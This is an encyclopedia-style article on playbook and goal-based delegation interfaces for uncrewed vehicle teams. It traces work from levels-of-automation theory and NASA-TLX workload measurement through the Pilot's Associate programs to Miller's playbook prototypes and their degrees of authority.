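# Playbook and goal-based delegation interfaces for commanding teams of uncrewed vehicles

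## From flying one vehicle to directing a team

A delegation interface lets an operator assign tasks to automation in as much or as little detail as the operator chooses. Engineers have developed these interfaces chiefly for teams of uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submersibles. The operator can steer one vehicle by hand, state a goal and leave the method to software, or call a play, which is a named, pre-defined pattern of behavior for one or more vehicles. The playbook interfaces of the early 2000s took their name from play-calling in team sports such as American football, where a quarterback names a play and the ten other players know what to do.

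The practical motive was to reduce staffing. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, wrote that the uncrewed surveillance and combat aircraft then in use in Afghanistan reportedly needed four to five controllers each while in flight. Each controller was fully occupied with low-level control of the aircraft, its sensors or its other systems, often by joystick. The aircraft generally flew alone, and on flights inside the United States crewed aircraft had to stay out of the airspace they used. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was by then funding work toward having one person control five or more combat aircraft in a realistic simulation. With five aircraft per person, the labor per aircraft would fall by a factor of 20 to 25. That program has ended, but the Pentagon still pursues the goal through its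 orchestrator program, which seeks software that turns one operator's orders into coordinated tasks for vehicles of different types and makers.

Better joysticks could not have closed that gap. Under manual control, the operator watches the aircraft drift, corrects it with the stick, checks the result and corrects it again. When the operator looks away, nobody is making corrections. An operator who alternates between two aircraft must recall at every switch where the other one was and what it was doing. The two tasks also compete for the same mental resources. The psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory holds that people combine tasks well when the tasks draw on different mental resources and badly when they draw on the same ones. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver, who can listen to directions more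 easily than read them. Flying two aircraft with two joysticks takes the same eyes and hands and the same kind of spatial judgment. Miller and colleagues concluded that people cannot continuously control several vehicles at once by joystick. They thought that a full crew for each vehicle might work, but that it would make the team less cost-effective and fit for fewer jobs.

### Supervisory control and levels of automation

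In supervisory control, a computer uses feedback to control the vehicle from moment to moment, while a person instructs, monitors and corrects the computer at intervals. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five roles: planning, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the outcome (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010, *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*). Someone supervising a drone that searches a valley picks the area and search pattern, enters them, watches the track and video, stops the search if the weather worsens, and chooses a tighter pattern next time if this one missed a ravine. Careless planning leads to more monitoring and intervention later.

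The number of vehicles one person can supervise depends on how much each vehicle does on its own. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which people commanding missiles could handle up to 16 before their performance fell, close to the limit of 17 aircraft found in studies of air traffic controllers. Other studies found lower limits for uncrewed aircraft, and in many cases the limit fell as each vehicle needed more manual work.

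The usual scale for describing how much the computer does goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made a ten-level version standard. At level 1 the person makes every decision and takes every action. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person as necessary, at level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its own rules call for it. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. The step from 5 to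 6 probably matters most to a busy supervisor, because a level 6 system goes ahead even if the operator is looking elsewhere, while a level 5 system waits for approval.

These ten levels describe the choice of an action. Parasuraman and colleagues treated that choice as one of four stages of work, along with gathering information, analyzing it and carrying out the action. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. A drone might collect video with no human help, mark possible vehicles for a person to confirm, and leave the decision about what to follow entirely to that person. A single level for the whole system would hide these differences. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it, which applies well to the supervisor, whose job is now largely instructing and watching.

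Designers have traditionally fixed the level of automation in advance, and *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's known drawbacks to that practice. There are two ways to make the level flexible. Adaptable automation changes its role when the operator tells it to, as an aircraft's autopilot does when the pilot switches it on or off. Adaptive automation changes its role by itself, for instance by taking over a task when the operator's errors or heart rate suggest overload. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024) distinguish the two by who decides when and how far to delegate. A delegation interface is adaptable, since the operator does the delegating. But deciding what to hand over is itself a task, and an overloaded operator may have no time for it. Adaptive automation would help at that moment, but it would change the operator's job without being asked.

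### Workload, situation awareness and complacency

Delegation should reduce mental workload, which *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, a 1988 chapter by Hart and Staveland, defines as the burden on a person of reaching a given level of performance. By this definition, two operators can complete the same mission equally well but experience quite different workloads. The chapter also introduced the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which remains by far the most common way to measure workload.

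The operator fills it in during a task or just after it. There are six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and the operator's own performance. Each is a line with 20 equal intervals that yields a rating from 0 to 100, and on the performance scale a high number means a poor result. According to the manual from NASA, the operator then goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight *w*. With *r* for the rating, the overall score is

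score = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

where 15 is the sum of the weights. Suppose that an operator rates a surveillance mission 70 for mental demand, 60 for time pressure, 55 for effort, 40 for frustration, 30 for performance and 10 for physical demand, and that the weights come out as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The score is 865 / 15, or about 58. A plain average of the same six ratings is about 44.

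Many researchers skip the NASA-TLX weighting and report the plain average, which they call raw TLX. Researchers disagree about whether skipping it matters. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two versions. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Babaei and colleagues call the weighting obsolete, but *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues that the full procedure yields more insight for a reasonable burden on participants.

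Workload scores need careful interpretation. Hart saw no agreed "redline" above which workload is too high, and thought the field was far from having one. Babaei and colleagues report a review of 556 papers in which scores averaged 42, and another review in which people who had nothing to do but wait still scored 12 and 15. They add that a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60, because ratings appear to follow an S-shaped curve. Performance can also affect the ratings, since people who have just done badly tend to remember the task as harder. Rankings are fairly reliable, as Hart and Staveland found that people who disagree about absolute ratings still rank tasks consistently. Comparing two interfaces with the same operators in the same study is therefore much more informative than comparing scores from different laboratories.

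Hart notes that a vigilance task that looks undemanding can produce extremely high workload ratings because it is boring. An operator who hands the flying to software and then watches a map for four hours may therefore not report the lower workload that the designer expected.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For the supervisor of four drones, it would include noticing that one is low on fuel, realizing that it must leave before its replacement arrives, and foreseeing that a road will then go unwatched for ten minutes. Researchers often measure it by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking the operator questions. Low workload does not guarantee good situation awareness. Hart found that the two rose together in some studies, moved in opposite directions in others, and were unrelated in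 still others. She considered situation awareness as useful a concept as workload, and as ill-defined.

Even diligent operators can become complacent, checking too little on automation that usually works. If a route planner makes a serious mistake once in 200 routes and a proper check takes half a minute, the operator spends 100 minutes checking for each mistake caught, and usually has better uses for that time. Chen and colleagues warn that the highest level of automation encourages complacency because it leaves the supervisor only monitoring. They also describe the related error of following a machine's bad advice. In a 2008 simulation by Manzey and colleagues, with an aid that diagnosed faults and was occasionally wrong, about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Participants with the most automation also did worse when they had to return to manual work. The aid still improved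 performance overall, so simply advising operators to trust automation less does little to solve the problem.

### The scale of orders

Granularity is how detailed an order is, which is separate from the level of automation, or how much authority the computer has. The table lists six kinds of order, from most to least detailed, for a single mission in which four drones must watch a bridge overnight and report any vehicle that crosses it.

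| Kind of order | The order for the bridge mission | What it leaves to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Stick control | The operator holds one drone over the bridge by hand and points its camera | Keeping the drone stable |
| Waypoint | Drone 2, fly to this point at 300 meters, then to that one | Speed, heading and turns between the points |
| Single-vehicle behavior | Drone 2, circle the bridge and keep the camera on it | The path around the bridge and the camera angles |
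| Team play | Overwatch, north bridge, until dawn | Which drone goes first, the routes, the spacing, the timing of reliefs |
| Goal | Report any vehicle on the bridge within one minute, all night | The method itself, including how many drones to use and which sensors |
| Standing priorities | The bridge comes before the road; always keep one drone in reserve | What to do and when, including responses to events that nobody has foreseen |

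The largest change comes with the team play. Under the first three kinds of order, the operator directs each vehicle separately, so ten drones need ten orders, and the work grows with the size of the team even if each order is quick to give. A team play directs four drones or ten with one order. This makes it plausible for one person to direct a team, but the operator no longer chooses what any particular drone does. Standing priorities go further because they stay in force and apply to situations that arise hours after the operator set them.

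An operator does not have to stay on one row. Three drones can run the play while the operator steers the fourth by hand to look under the bridge. Miller and colleagues say that good delegation among people also requires this flexibility. A supervisor who doubts that a subordinate can manage a task gives more explicit instructions and watches more closely.

The row doesn't fix the level of automation either. If the software works out a plan for the overwatch play and waits for approval, the operator is at level 5; if it launches the drones unless the operator objects within 30 seconds, the operator is at level 6. Both operators gave the same order, but the first saves less effort because they must read the plan and answer. Miller and colleagues note that a supervisor can hand over partial authority, with a duty to check back before certain steps, but that handing over more authority reduces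 the supervisor's workload more.

The same rule limits what the operator can know. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that people cannot in most circumstances be aware of everything their automation is doing, and why, if it is to save them any mental effort. A higher-level order saves effort by leaving decisions to the machine, so the operator sees fewer of them. In the bridge mission, an operator who calls the play does not know every route, as one who set the waypoints would. If the software sends the relief drone over a village that the operator would have avoided, the operator finds out only by inspecting the route, and inspecting every route takes much of the effort that the play was meant to save.

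## Cockpit assistants that inferred the pilot's intent, 1986–1999

Giving even a short order takes some time and attention. In the 1980s American engineers tried to spare fighter pilots that effort with software that would watch what the pilot did, infer the pilot's goal, and help without waiting for an instruction. The largest early attempt was the Pilot's Associate, for single-seat fighters. DARPA paid for it and ran it jointly with the Air Force, which worried that pilots were receiving more information than they could absorb. DARPA also wanted a test bed, and *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) lists among the program's objectives a realistic trial of speech processing, parallel computing and knowledge-based systems, which are programs that reason from stored expert knowledge.

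Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas won parallel contracts of about $40 million each in 1985, and each had completed a full simulated mission by 1991 (Miller and Dorneich, 2006, *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*). Christopher Miller, who led the 2002 work on the playbook interface, had worked on associate systems for 17 years by 2006. He and Dorneich count more than 15 major programs in at least five countries that adopted the idea and together cost at least $240 million. The designers chose "associate" over "assistant" or "coach" because they wanted software with some authority to start tasks and interrupt the pilot, though always in service of the pilot's goals.

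*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes five cooperating subsystems. Situation assessment tracked the world outside the aircraft, and system status tracked the aircraft itself. A tactics planner worked out responses to immediate threats, and a mission planner worked out responses to their effects on the briefed mission. The pilot-vehicle interface connected the other four to the pilot. For example, if a missile site's radar came on along the route, situation assessment would identify the site and system status would report whether the jammer worked. The tactics planner would propose an evasive turn, and the mission planner would check that the detour left enough fuel to reach the target. The interface would then select what to show the pilot, and when.

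### From actions to plans

None of this helps much unless the software can infer fairly well what the pilot is trying to do. A hard left turn may be the start of an attack, an escape from a missile or a change of course, and the pilot needs different information for each.

The Pilot's Associate handled this with a plan-goal graph, which the engineer Norman Geddes developed. A goal is a state of the world that the pilot wants, and a plan is a way of reaching it. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes the graph as a linked hierarchy in which plans and goals interleave. The goal of surviving a missile attack, for example, might have three plans under it: outmaneuver the missile, jam its radar, or destroy the launcher. Jamming the radar has smaller goals, such as getting the jammer onto the right frequency. The lowest level consists of single actions that the cockpit can register, such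 as a switch press.

If the pilot's latest action was an expected step in a plan already under way, the software looked for no other explanation. Otherwise, it searched up the graph from the action to the plans that could include it, and from those plans to the goals they served, looking for a link to a goal the pilot was already pursuing. A single link identified the new plan. If there were several, the software waited for later actions to rule some of them out. If there were none, the pilot had either made a mistake or was following a plan that the designers had never entered.

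In the missile example, the hard turn alone fits both evasion and attack. If the pilot then releases chaff, the metal foil that confuses radar, only evasion fits. The software can now bring up the threat display and suggest a heading. It can also run the jammer if the pilot has authorized that.

Miller and Dorneich report that pilots generally gave this authorization before takeoff, approving the specific things an associate could do or the level of autonomy it could use. Within those limits, the associate worked as adaptive automation and could operate radios, sensors, flight controls and even weapons.

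An assistant could infer only the plans that someone had put into the graph, and adding them was slow. Miller and Victor Riley describe one remedy in a paper in Taylor and Reising (1995), *The Human-Electronic Crew*. Their team recorded simulator flights in which a pilot achieved a known goal using a plan that the Pilot's Associate lacked, and a learning program built the missing plan from the recording. This cut the time to add a tactical plan from about a week to about an hour. But Miller and Riley concluded that individual pilots, and the procedures of different teams, varied too much for a single general associate to help anyone substantially.

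### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

Merkel considered a helicopter version in *Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate* (1987). The Army eventually paid nearly $80 million for one, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which was its largest research and development program for much of the 1990s. The contractor was McDonnell Douglas, which soon merged with Boeing. Miller and Dorneich date the award to 1995, but Miller and Riley described their work on the program at a workshop in September 1994.

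A helicopter crew's intent was harder to infer than a fighter pilot's. A fighter pilot's tasks tend to come in a fixed order, but a helicopter can slow down, stop and hover, so its crew has many more choices about what to do next. New orders also redirect helicopter crews more often. Miller and Riley proposed to track the crew's goals more closely than their plans, since goals are more general and come before plans. Software that has identified the goal can give some useful help even when it can't tell which plan the crew has chosen. The software also had to work out which of the two pilots was doing what, because they trade tasks.

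*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes the Cockpit Information Manager, the part of the system that the crew saw. It used a network of all the tasks the crew could perform in the aircraft, with alternative methods for each. Before takeoff, the designers fitted the network to the mission plan. In flight, each task became active or complete when the pilots took certain actions or sensors detected certain events. A separate component, the Crew Intent Estimator, compared the pilots' actions with the plan and changed the set of active tasks when the crew seemed to be doing something else.

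Whenever that set changed, the manager generated a new cockpit arrangement. It first checked who could do each task. For a spot report, a short message describing an enemy sighting, the pilots might have approved three options: the copilot sends it, the software prepares it for the copilot's approval, or the software sends it alone. These correspond roughly to levels 1, 5 and 7 on the ten-level scale, and the pilots could mark one as their preference. The manager then listed the information each task required, in order of priority, and assigned it to symbols, sounds and screens. Finally, it estimated the crew's workload and scored the arrangement, with penalties for missing information, unstable displays and departures from what pilots expected. If time remained, it searched for a better-scoring arrangement.

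Miller and Hannen illustrate the process with a mission that lasts about two minutes:

| Task | Why the software makes it active | What changes on the screens |
|---|---|---|
| Flying in | The mission plan calls for it | The map covers a wide area and shows routes and passage points |
| Actions on contact (the crew's response to an unexpected enemy) | Sensors detect a threat, or the crew's behavior suggests one | The map zooms in on the threat and swaps navigation symbols for threat symbols |
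| Attack | The crew appears to intend to engage | A weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page, and pop-up windows move clear of important threats |
| Flying out | The attack is over | Navigation symbols return |

In the second row, the estimator inferred small-arms fire because no sensor of the time could detect it. It looked for a pattern of evasive maneuvers, weapons swinging round, and certain radio calls that suggested the crew was under fire.

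The earlier associate programs had given pilots no direct way to see or correct the inferred intent. The helicopter had four small lighted buttons for this at the upper right of each pilot's instrument panel. They showed, in words, the software's current estimate of the mission phase, the pilot's top task, the copilot's top task and the associate's own top task. If an entry was wrong, a pilot could press its button and enter the correct information. The crew could also switch off any of the manager's behaviors from a settings page.

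### Trials in the simulator and in flight

Miller and Hannen tested the system at Boeing's simulator in Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998, with four crews of two pilots. Each pilot had about 14 hours of classroom training and 11 hours in the simulator. Each crew then flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, half with the associate and half without it. The crews had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment in both conditions, so the comparison isolated the associate software. Because the developers had run short of time and money, they had implemented intent estimation for only one task, actions on contact, and had left task allocation out of the simulation.

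The average score on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire was 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. Ratings of time pressure fell from 62 to 46 and ratings of effort from 63 to 49. On a separate questionnaire with a five-point scale, the pilots rated themselves more than half a point more effective with the associate. However, their ratings of their own performance on the NASA-TLX did not differ reliably, so the gain in effectiveness is less certain than the drop in workload.

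The software sometimes guessed wrong. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), the pilots rated how often it recognized actions on contact when it should at 4.15. They rated how often it declared actions on contact when they meant to fly on past the threat at 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". Such an error could rearrange the screens around an enemy that the crew had decided to ignore. Miller and Hannen planned to improve the software's ability to distinguish an unexpected contact from a deliberate attack.

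Despite these errors, all eight pilots left every behavior switched on throughout the full missions. They called the manager almost always predictable and rated the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 for usefulness, where 4 meant "of considerable use". Of the four display behaviors that the trial tested directly, three met the developers' target of 3.5. Miller and Hannen suggest that predictability and the buttons may explain why the pilots put up with the mistakes. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) lends this some support. It found that users were more satisfied with an adaptive interface when it was more predictable and more accurate, and that greater accuracy also improved their performance.

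The trial was small, and the people who ran it had built the system. It also tested the whole associate, including six planners that suggested routes, attacks and other actions, so the results cannot show how much of the lower workload came from inferring intent. A test with one inferred task gives little evidence of how often the software would have erred with dozens of tasks to choose from.

The Army then flew the associate in a modified Longbow Apache helicopter, in more than 90 live tests over twelve months ending in 1999. Robertson presented the work to helicopter engineers the following year in *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System*. Miller and Dorneich give no ratings or error counts from the flights, so the evidence on how pilots reacted to the associate's wrong guesses comes mainly from the simulator.

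### Inferring or asking

The strongest argument for inference is that it requires no input from the pilot, which matters most when a crew is under fire. Inference can also catch errors, since an action that fits no sensible plan may be a slip. *ALLY* describes a computer associate for operators of a simulated NASA satellite control center, who did at least as well with it as with a human associate and in some cases better. That result supports the associate as a whole, and inference was only one possible source of the benefit.

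The first argument for asking pilots their intent is that it keeps them in control. Miller and Dorneich warn designers against relying too heavily on inferred intent, because operators then feel out of control and may actually be. Pilots often refused to use associates in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override them. Aircrew at the 1994 workshop likewise accepted an electronic crew member so long as it produced no surprises and they stayed in charge. Miller and Dorneich also argue on moral grounds that a pilot who answers for the aircraft's actions must have the final say over them. They present these views as personal opinion, and by 2006 Miller was already developing interfaces in which the operator states the task. But the helicopter pilots' ratings also support asking. The pilots valued their four buttons highly, although these were a tiny part of an $80 million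 program.

Miller and Riley had argued in 1994 that crews should be able to declare their intent, though the associate should never require it. They judged that the benefit might be worth a small increase in workload. The buttons that let a pilot correct a wrong guess also raised the question of whether the pilot should press one first, so the software would not have to guess. The answer depends on how often the software guesses wrong, how much harm a wrong guess does before the pilot notices, and how busy the pilot is. Inference may still be better in a cockpit under fire.

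Intent is harder to infer when one person supervises several uncrewed vehicles. The helicopter software inferred it from a steady stream of maneuvers, weapon movements and radio calls. A supervisor who has handed the flying to automation produces far fewer actions, and one click on a map could serve any of several purposes for any of the vehicles. *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009) nevertheless argues for giving pilots of uncrewed aircraft an associate, because they make critical decisions under stress while thousands of miles from the vehicle. That argument is most convincing for a pilot who still flies a single aircraft and so gives the software plenty of evidence of intent.

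By then, Miller and Harry Funk, who had both worked on the helicopter associate, had moved away from inferring the pilot's intent. In the design Miller describes in *Delegation Architectures*, the operator names the task, and software works out the remaining steps from a task hierarchy that the operator and software share, much like the network in the helicopter.

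## The playbook and its five ways of delegating, 1999–2007

Miller had been working since at least 1997 toward an interface in which the operator names the task. That year he and Robert Goldman gave a conference paper on "tasking" interfaces, subtitled "Associates that know who's the boss". By 1999 they and Michael Pelican had applied the idea to uncrewed combat aircraft. Honeywell paid for the first prototype of what became the playbook, and Goldman did much of the work on its planning software.

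The work then moved into a larger program. DARPA's *Mixed Initiative Control of Automa-Teams (MICA)* (2001) invited proposals for theory, algorithms and simulations to coordinate the planning and control of teams of semi-autonomous machines. "Mixed initiative" means that either the operator or the software may propose or change the plan. The program aimed to put one person in charge of five or more combat aircraft. Honeywell Laboratories took part, with Miller and Funk's company, Smart Information Flow Technologies, as its subcontractor. *Providing Appropriate Situation Awareness within a Mixed-Initiative Control System* (Whitlow, Dorneich and colleagues, 2002) described a design for teams of up to thirty.

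### Delegation among people

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller points out that people have been getting results from independent agents, namely other people, for millennia. He uses "delegation" for a relationship in which a supervisor has authority over a subordinate but does not direct every part of the work. Delegation has six requirements. The supervisor stays responsible for the outcome and keeps the corresponding authority. The supervisor can give instructions at any level of detail. The subordinate knows the work well, and the supervisor knows what the subordinate can and can't do. The two share a language for giving instructions. Each order defines the range of decisions the subordinate may now make.

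Most of the engineers' work went into designing the shared language. It has to be quick to use and let the supervisor refer directly to tasks, goals and constraints. A joystick doesn't meet the second requirement, because it can express a left turn but not "attack from the north, and stay out of the valley".

Sports teams use plays to delegate. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) gives the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which several players run far downfield and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The name refers to both a goal, gaining a lot of ground, and a limited range of ways to reach it. Players can run countless patterns within a Hail Mary, but a running play that gained just as much ground would not count as one. The captain can narrow the range by telling four players which routes to run, or turn the play into a new one by having the quarterback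 fake the pass and run.

A play settles some decisions and leaves others open, and the caller can make as many of the remaining ones as time allows. Miller's team wanted an operator to have the same choice with a team of aircraft.

### A level of automation as a pattern of permissions

This way of giving orders does not fit the ten-level scale well, because the operator may delegate one part of a task completely and keep another. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) therefore redefined a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorizations across tasks. This definition divides work much more finely than the four-stage model of 2000, which Parasuraman also helped write.

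Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, describes gathering information, one of the four stages, as a bundle of tasks, such as choosing where to point a sensor and how to configure it. A designer can list these tasks and state who decides each one, instead of rating the automation of the whole stage as "high". By this account, automation increases when the software takes on a broader task, acts with less checking, or controls more equipment.

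Miller proposed seven degrees of authority for each task. With full authority, the software does the task and doesn't have to report. With inform authority, it must report, but the operator can't stop it. With override authority, the operator can stop it. With approval authority, the software waits for consent before it acts. With recommend authority, it proposes a plan, and the operator decides who carries it out. With monitor authority, the operator plans and the software only offers criticism. The last degree is none, where the operator hasn't delegated the task.

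His example is a play called "Overfly target", in which an aircraft takes off, flies to a target through a series of waypoints, photographs it and ends the mission. An operator might grant the software approval authority for takeoff, full authority for the flight to the target, recommend authority for the photographs and inform authority for ending the mission. The same degrees apply to equipment, so the software could use a company's own drone freely but would need permission to use the battalion's. The degrees can also set fixed limits. If standing rules of engagement require a person to approve every weapon release, the software can never have more than approval authority for a task that includes one.

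The playbook prototypes had not reached this point. Miller acknowledges that they let the operator delegate broader or narrower tasks but kept the planner's authority largely constant. The planner could develop any plan that followed the operator's instructions, and it submitted the plan for approval before or during execution. It could use any equipment within its reach that the operator had not restricted.

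### From the operator's order to the aircraft

The operator gives orders through a user interface, using tasks from the shared task model, a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks that the planner also uses. The planner, which the team called the Mission Analysis Component, checks whether an order is feasible and fills in missing details until the plan is executable. It can use specialized programs for this, such as a route finder. During the flight, an event handler adjusts the finished plan from moment to moment and passes instructions to conventional control algorithms, which move the aircraft and its sensors.

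Miller and colleagues label the planner's output "provably correct plans" in their diagram of this chain, but that guarantee can be no better than the task model the planner uses to check the plans.

Because all the orders refer to one task model, different users can have different interfaces to it. Miller and colleagues imagine a lieutenant colonel with many aircraft who may give orders only at the upper levels of the hierarchy, and a captain who inspects a plan down to its lowest level. A pilot in flight might call "Reconnoiter" and name an area, leaving the uncrewed wingman to choose its path and speed.

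### The shared task model

The playbook's model describes what the vehicles can do, since those are the tasks that the operator will order, whereas a conventional task analysis describes what a person does. Miller and colleagues illustrate the model with a small example for combat aircraft. The top task, "Perform Mission", branches into combat air patrol, air attack and ground attack, and a mission normally uses one of these branches.

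A ground attack must contain an ingress (the flight in), an attack on the target and an egress (the flight out). It may also contain a task that suppresses air defenses, for which there are three known methods: artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. The model also sets the order of events. Within the ingress, takeoff comes first, and the aircraft may then assemble before they fly to the objective. Even before anyone picks a route or an aircraft, the choices about assembling and air defenses allow eight different outlines of a ground attack.

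Most tasks also have parameters to fill in. "Fly to Objective" needs a location, and every task has a start and an end time, which Miller and colleagues found particularly hard to specify in advance. Planning a mission therefore means choosing among branches and setting parameters.

Miller and colleagues define two lowest levels for such a hierarchy. One is the lowest task that a person can or would want to order. The other is the lowest task that the software must reason about to produce any movement, which depends on what input the event handler or control algorithms accept. Operators may need to order a particular speed or attitude in one application, while in another "Move to Position" may be the lowest task they ever order. In either case, the software still has to work out flap settings, trim and fuel flow. The two levels can coincide, but the human one is usually higher, partly because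 an operator who intervened at the lowest level could make the aircraft's control unstable.

The gap between the two levels also means that an order almost never describes the flight completely. Miller and colleagues write that a complete description would include details such as a flap setting of 3.17 degrees starting at 13:42:27.16. Nobody can know such details before the flight, because the need for a flap setting becomes clear only a fraction of a second ahead. The only complete descriptions are records of missions already flown. An operator therefore works with a partial description, which must contain enough for the software to do the rest.

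### Five ways to give an order

Miller lists five ways a supervisor can delegate and the subordinate's duty under each. An operator can combine these methods in one order.

| Method | What the operator gives | The machine's duty | Status in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A state of the world to bring about, such as a destroyed airfield | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't | Possible in principle |
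| Plan | A series of actions, such as an airfield-denial mission | Carry it out if possible, whatever the outcome, or report that it can't | Working in the playbook prototypes |
| Constraint | Actions or states to avoid, such as flying through a certain valley | Avoid them if possible, or report that it can't | Possible in principle |
| Stipulation | Actions or states that the plan must include, such as a rendezvous point | Include them if possible, or report that it can't | Working in the playbook prototypes |
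| Policy | The relative value of different outcomes | Get as much value as it can | Working in separate systems, not for vehicles |

Carrying out a plan does not always achieve its goal. For example, the aircraft could fly the whole airfield-denial mission and still leave the runway open. The prototypes could accept only plans, because their task model listed actions and left the purpose of each one implicit. Miller thought a modest change would fix this. The model would need to include goals explicitly, as the plan-goal graphs in the cockpit assistants did, with matching changes to the interface and planner. He expected constraints to be easier still. The interface would need a way to enter prohibitions, and the planner would have to respect them. He had not built support for either goals or constraints.

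His team had originally built the policy method for battlefield networks with too little capacity to serve every request. A commander could write rules in advance for how much each kind of message mattered, based on a request's owner, source, destination or type of content. For example, one rule might give all requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, while another gave 0.8 to weather data that a reconnaissance task needs sent from one particular satellite to one particular division. The software checked each request against the rules, normally from the most specific to the most general, and applied the first that matched. A program that allocated network capacity then used the resulting values to determine which requests to serve and in what order.

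The system also handled disagreements between commanders by letting each one choose how to combine their own value with the one from the level below. In Miller's illustration, a request matches a rule worth 0.9 at the lowest command. The next commander up values it at 0.5 and has chosen to replace the value from below, so the result is 0.5. The commander above that values it at 0.7 and has chosen to average, which gives (0.5 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.6.

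Policy is the only method in the table that doesn't require the software to report failure, since the software can always achieve some value, however little. It suits situations that the commander can't foresee, but if the commander's rules produce poor results, the software may not report them. Miller considered it fairly simple to add policy to a playbook, because any specific order already implies a priority. For example, a commander who calls one unit's airfield mission the most important is in effect saying that the unit should get its aircraft, fuel and munitions first. By 2005 Miller's team had not combined policy with a playbook.

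### Planning an airfield denial

The first prototype let a mission leader on the ground plan an attack by a team of simulated uncrewed F-16s. The upper half of the screen showed the plan so far, and the lower half showed the available aircraft, the resources already assigned and a terrain map.

The leader starts planning by choosing one of three top-level plays: Interdiction, Airfield Denial, or Suppress Enemy Air Defenses. Clicking Airfield Denial, for example, gives an order by plan. A menu then lets the leader either have the software plan the task or develop it further. The menu also lists optional subtasks, leaving out those the planner has found to be currently infeasible. The task model supplies the outline of the mission, with an ingress, an attack, an egress and possibly the suppression of air defenses before or during the attack.

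Before the outline can be flown, the leader must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Each is a stipulation, which the leader enters by selecting the item from the menu and clicking on the map. The software already links the click to a particular blank in a particular task, so the leader does not have to explain what the point is for. Planning software might be able to pick some of these items itself, but Miller and colleagues often required a person to supply certain ones, such as the target.

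The leader can now press "Finish Plan". According to Miller and colleagues, a workable plan for several aircraft took as few as five selections, which matches one play and four points. They thought better planning software could reduce the number further. The planner decides everything else, including which aircraft go, whether they fly in formation or dispersed, what route they take, and whether the mission includes an attack on air defenses.

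The planner fills these gaps by hierarchical task network planning, which replaces each broad task with one of its known sets of subtasks until the next program in the chain can accept every task. Its designers wanted it to fit familiar plans to a new situation quickly, not to invent new tactics. It also uses constraint propagation, which works out what each decision implies for the decisions still open. For example, if each aircraft can fly 900 kilometers on its fuel and the leader picks a target 400 kilometers from the base, the round trip takes 800 kilometers. The planner can then gray out any approach on the menu that would add more than 100 kilometers. If several complete plans remain, it selects one based on how much of the available resources each would use.

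The leader could instead open the ingress, which brings up a blank template. It offers a choice between formation and dispersed flight and requires a takeoff and at least one leg to a location. The leader might set an altitude limit for the takeoff, choose two of the aircraft by hand and leave the rest. The planner checks feasibility after each decision, so the leader doesn't spend time detailing a plan that is already impossible. The leader can stop at any point and hand the remaining decisions to the planner.

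The planner must either follow every instruction or report why it can't. If the leader in the fuel example stipulates a rendezvous point that adds 150 kilometers, no arrangement of subtasks will satisfy the order, and the planner must report the problem rather than move the rendezvous. When planning succeeds, the screen shows the planner's decisions, and the leader can withdraw earlier choices or pick a different feasible option. The planner can check only what it represents, so it can detect that a target is beyond the aircraft's range but not that the target is the wrong building.

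### Following the mission after the order

The MICA work moved from planning to supervising the aircraft in flight. Whitlow and colleagues estimated that dozens of system parameters could change thousands of times during a mission, and concluded that nobody should try to follow them all. They proposed using the task model to decide what to show the operator. An operator who delegates a task no longer needs the details of carrying it out, but still needs to know whether it is progressing and whether it has succeeded.

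Whitlow and colleagues added several ways for the operator to shape this information in advance. The operator could request an alert under chosen conditions, such as any aircraft running low on fuel before reaching its objective. Before the mission, the operator would edit a list of the information needed in each phase, and could mark points in the schedule at which to decide personally. The researchers also expected this preparation to help the operator notice what was missing from the list, because going through it requires imagining the mission.

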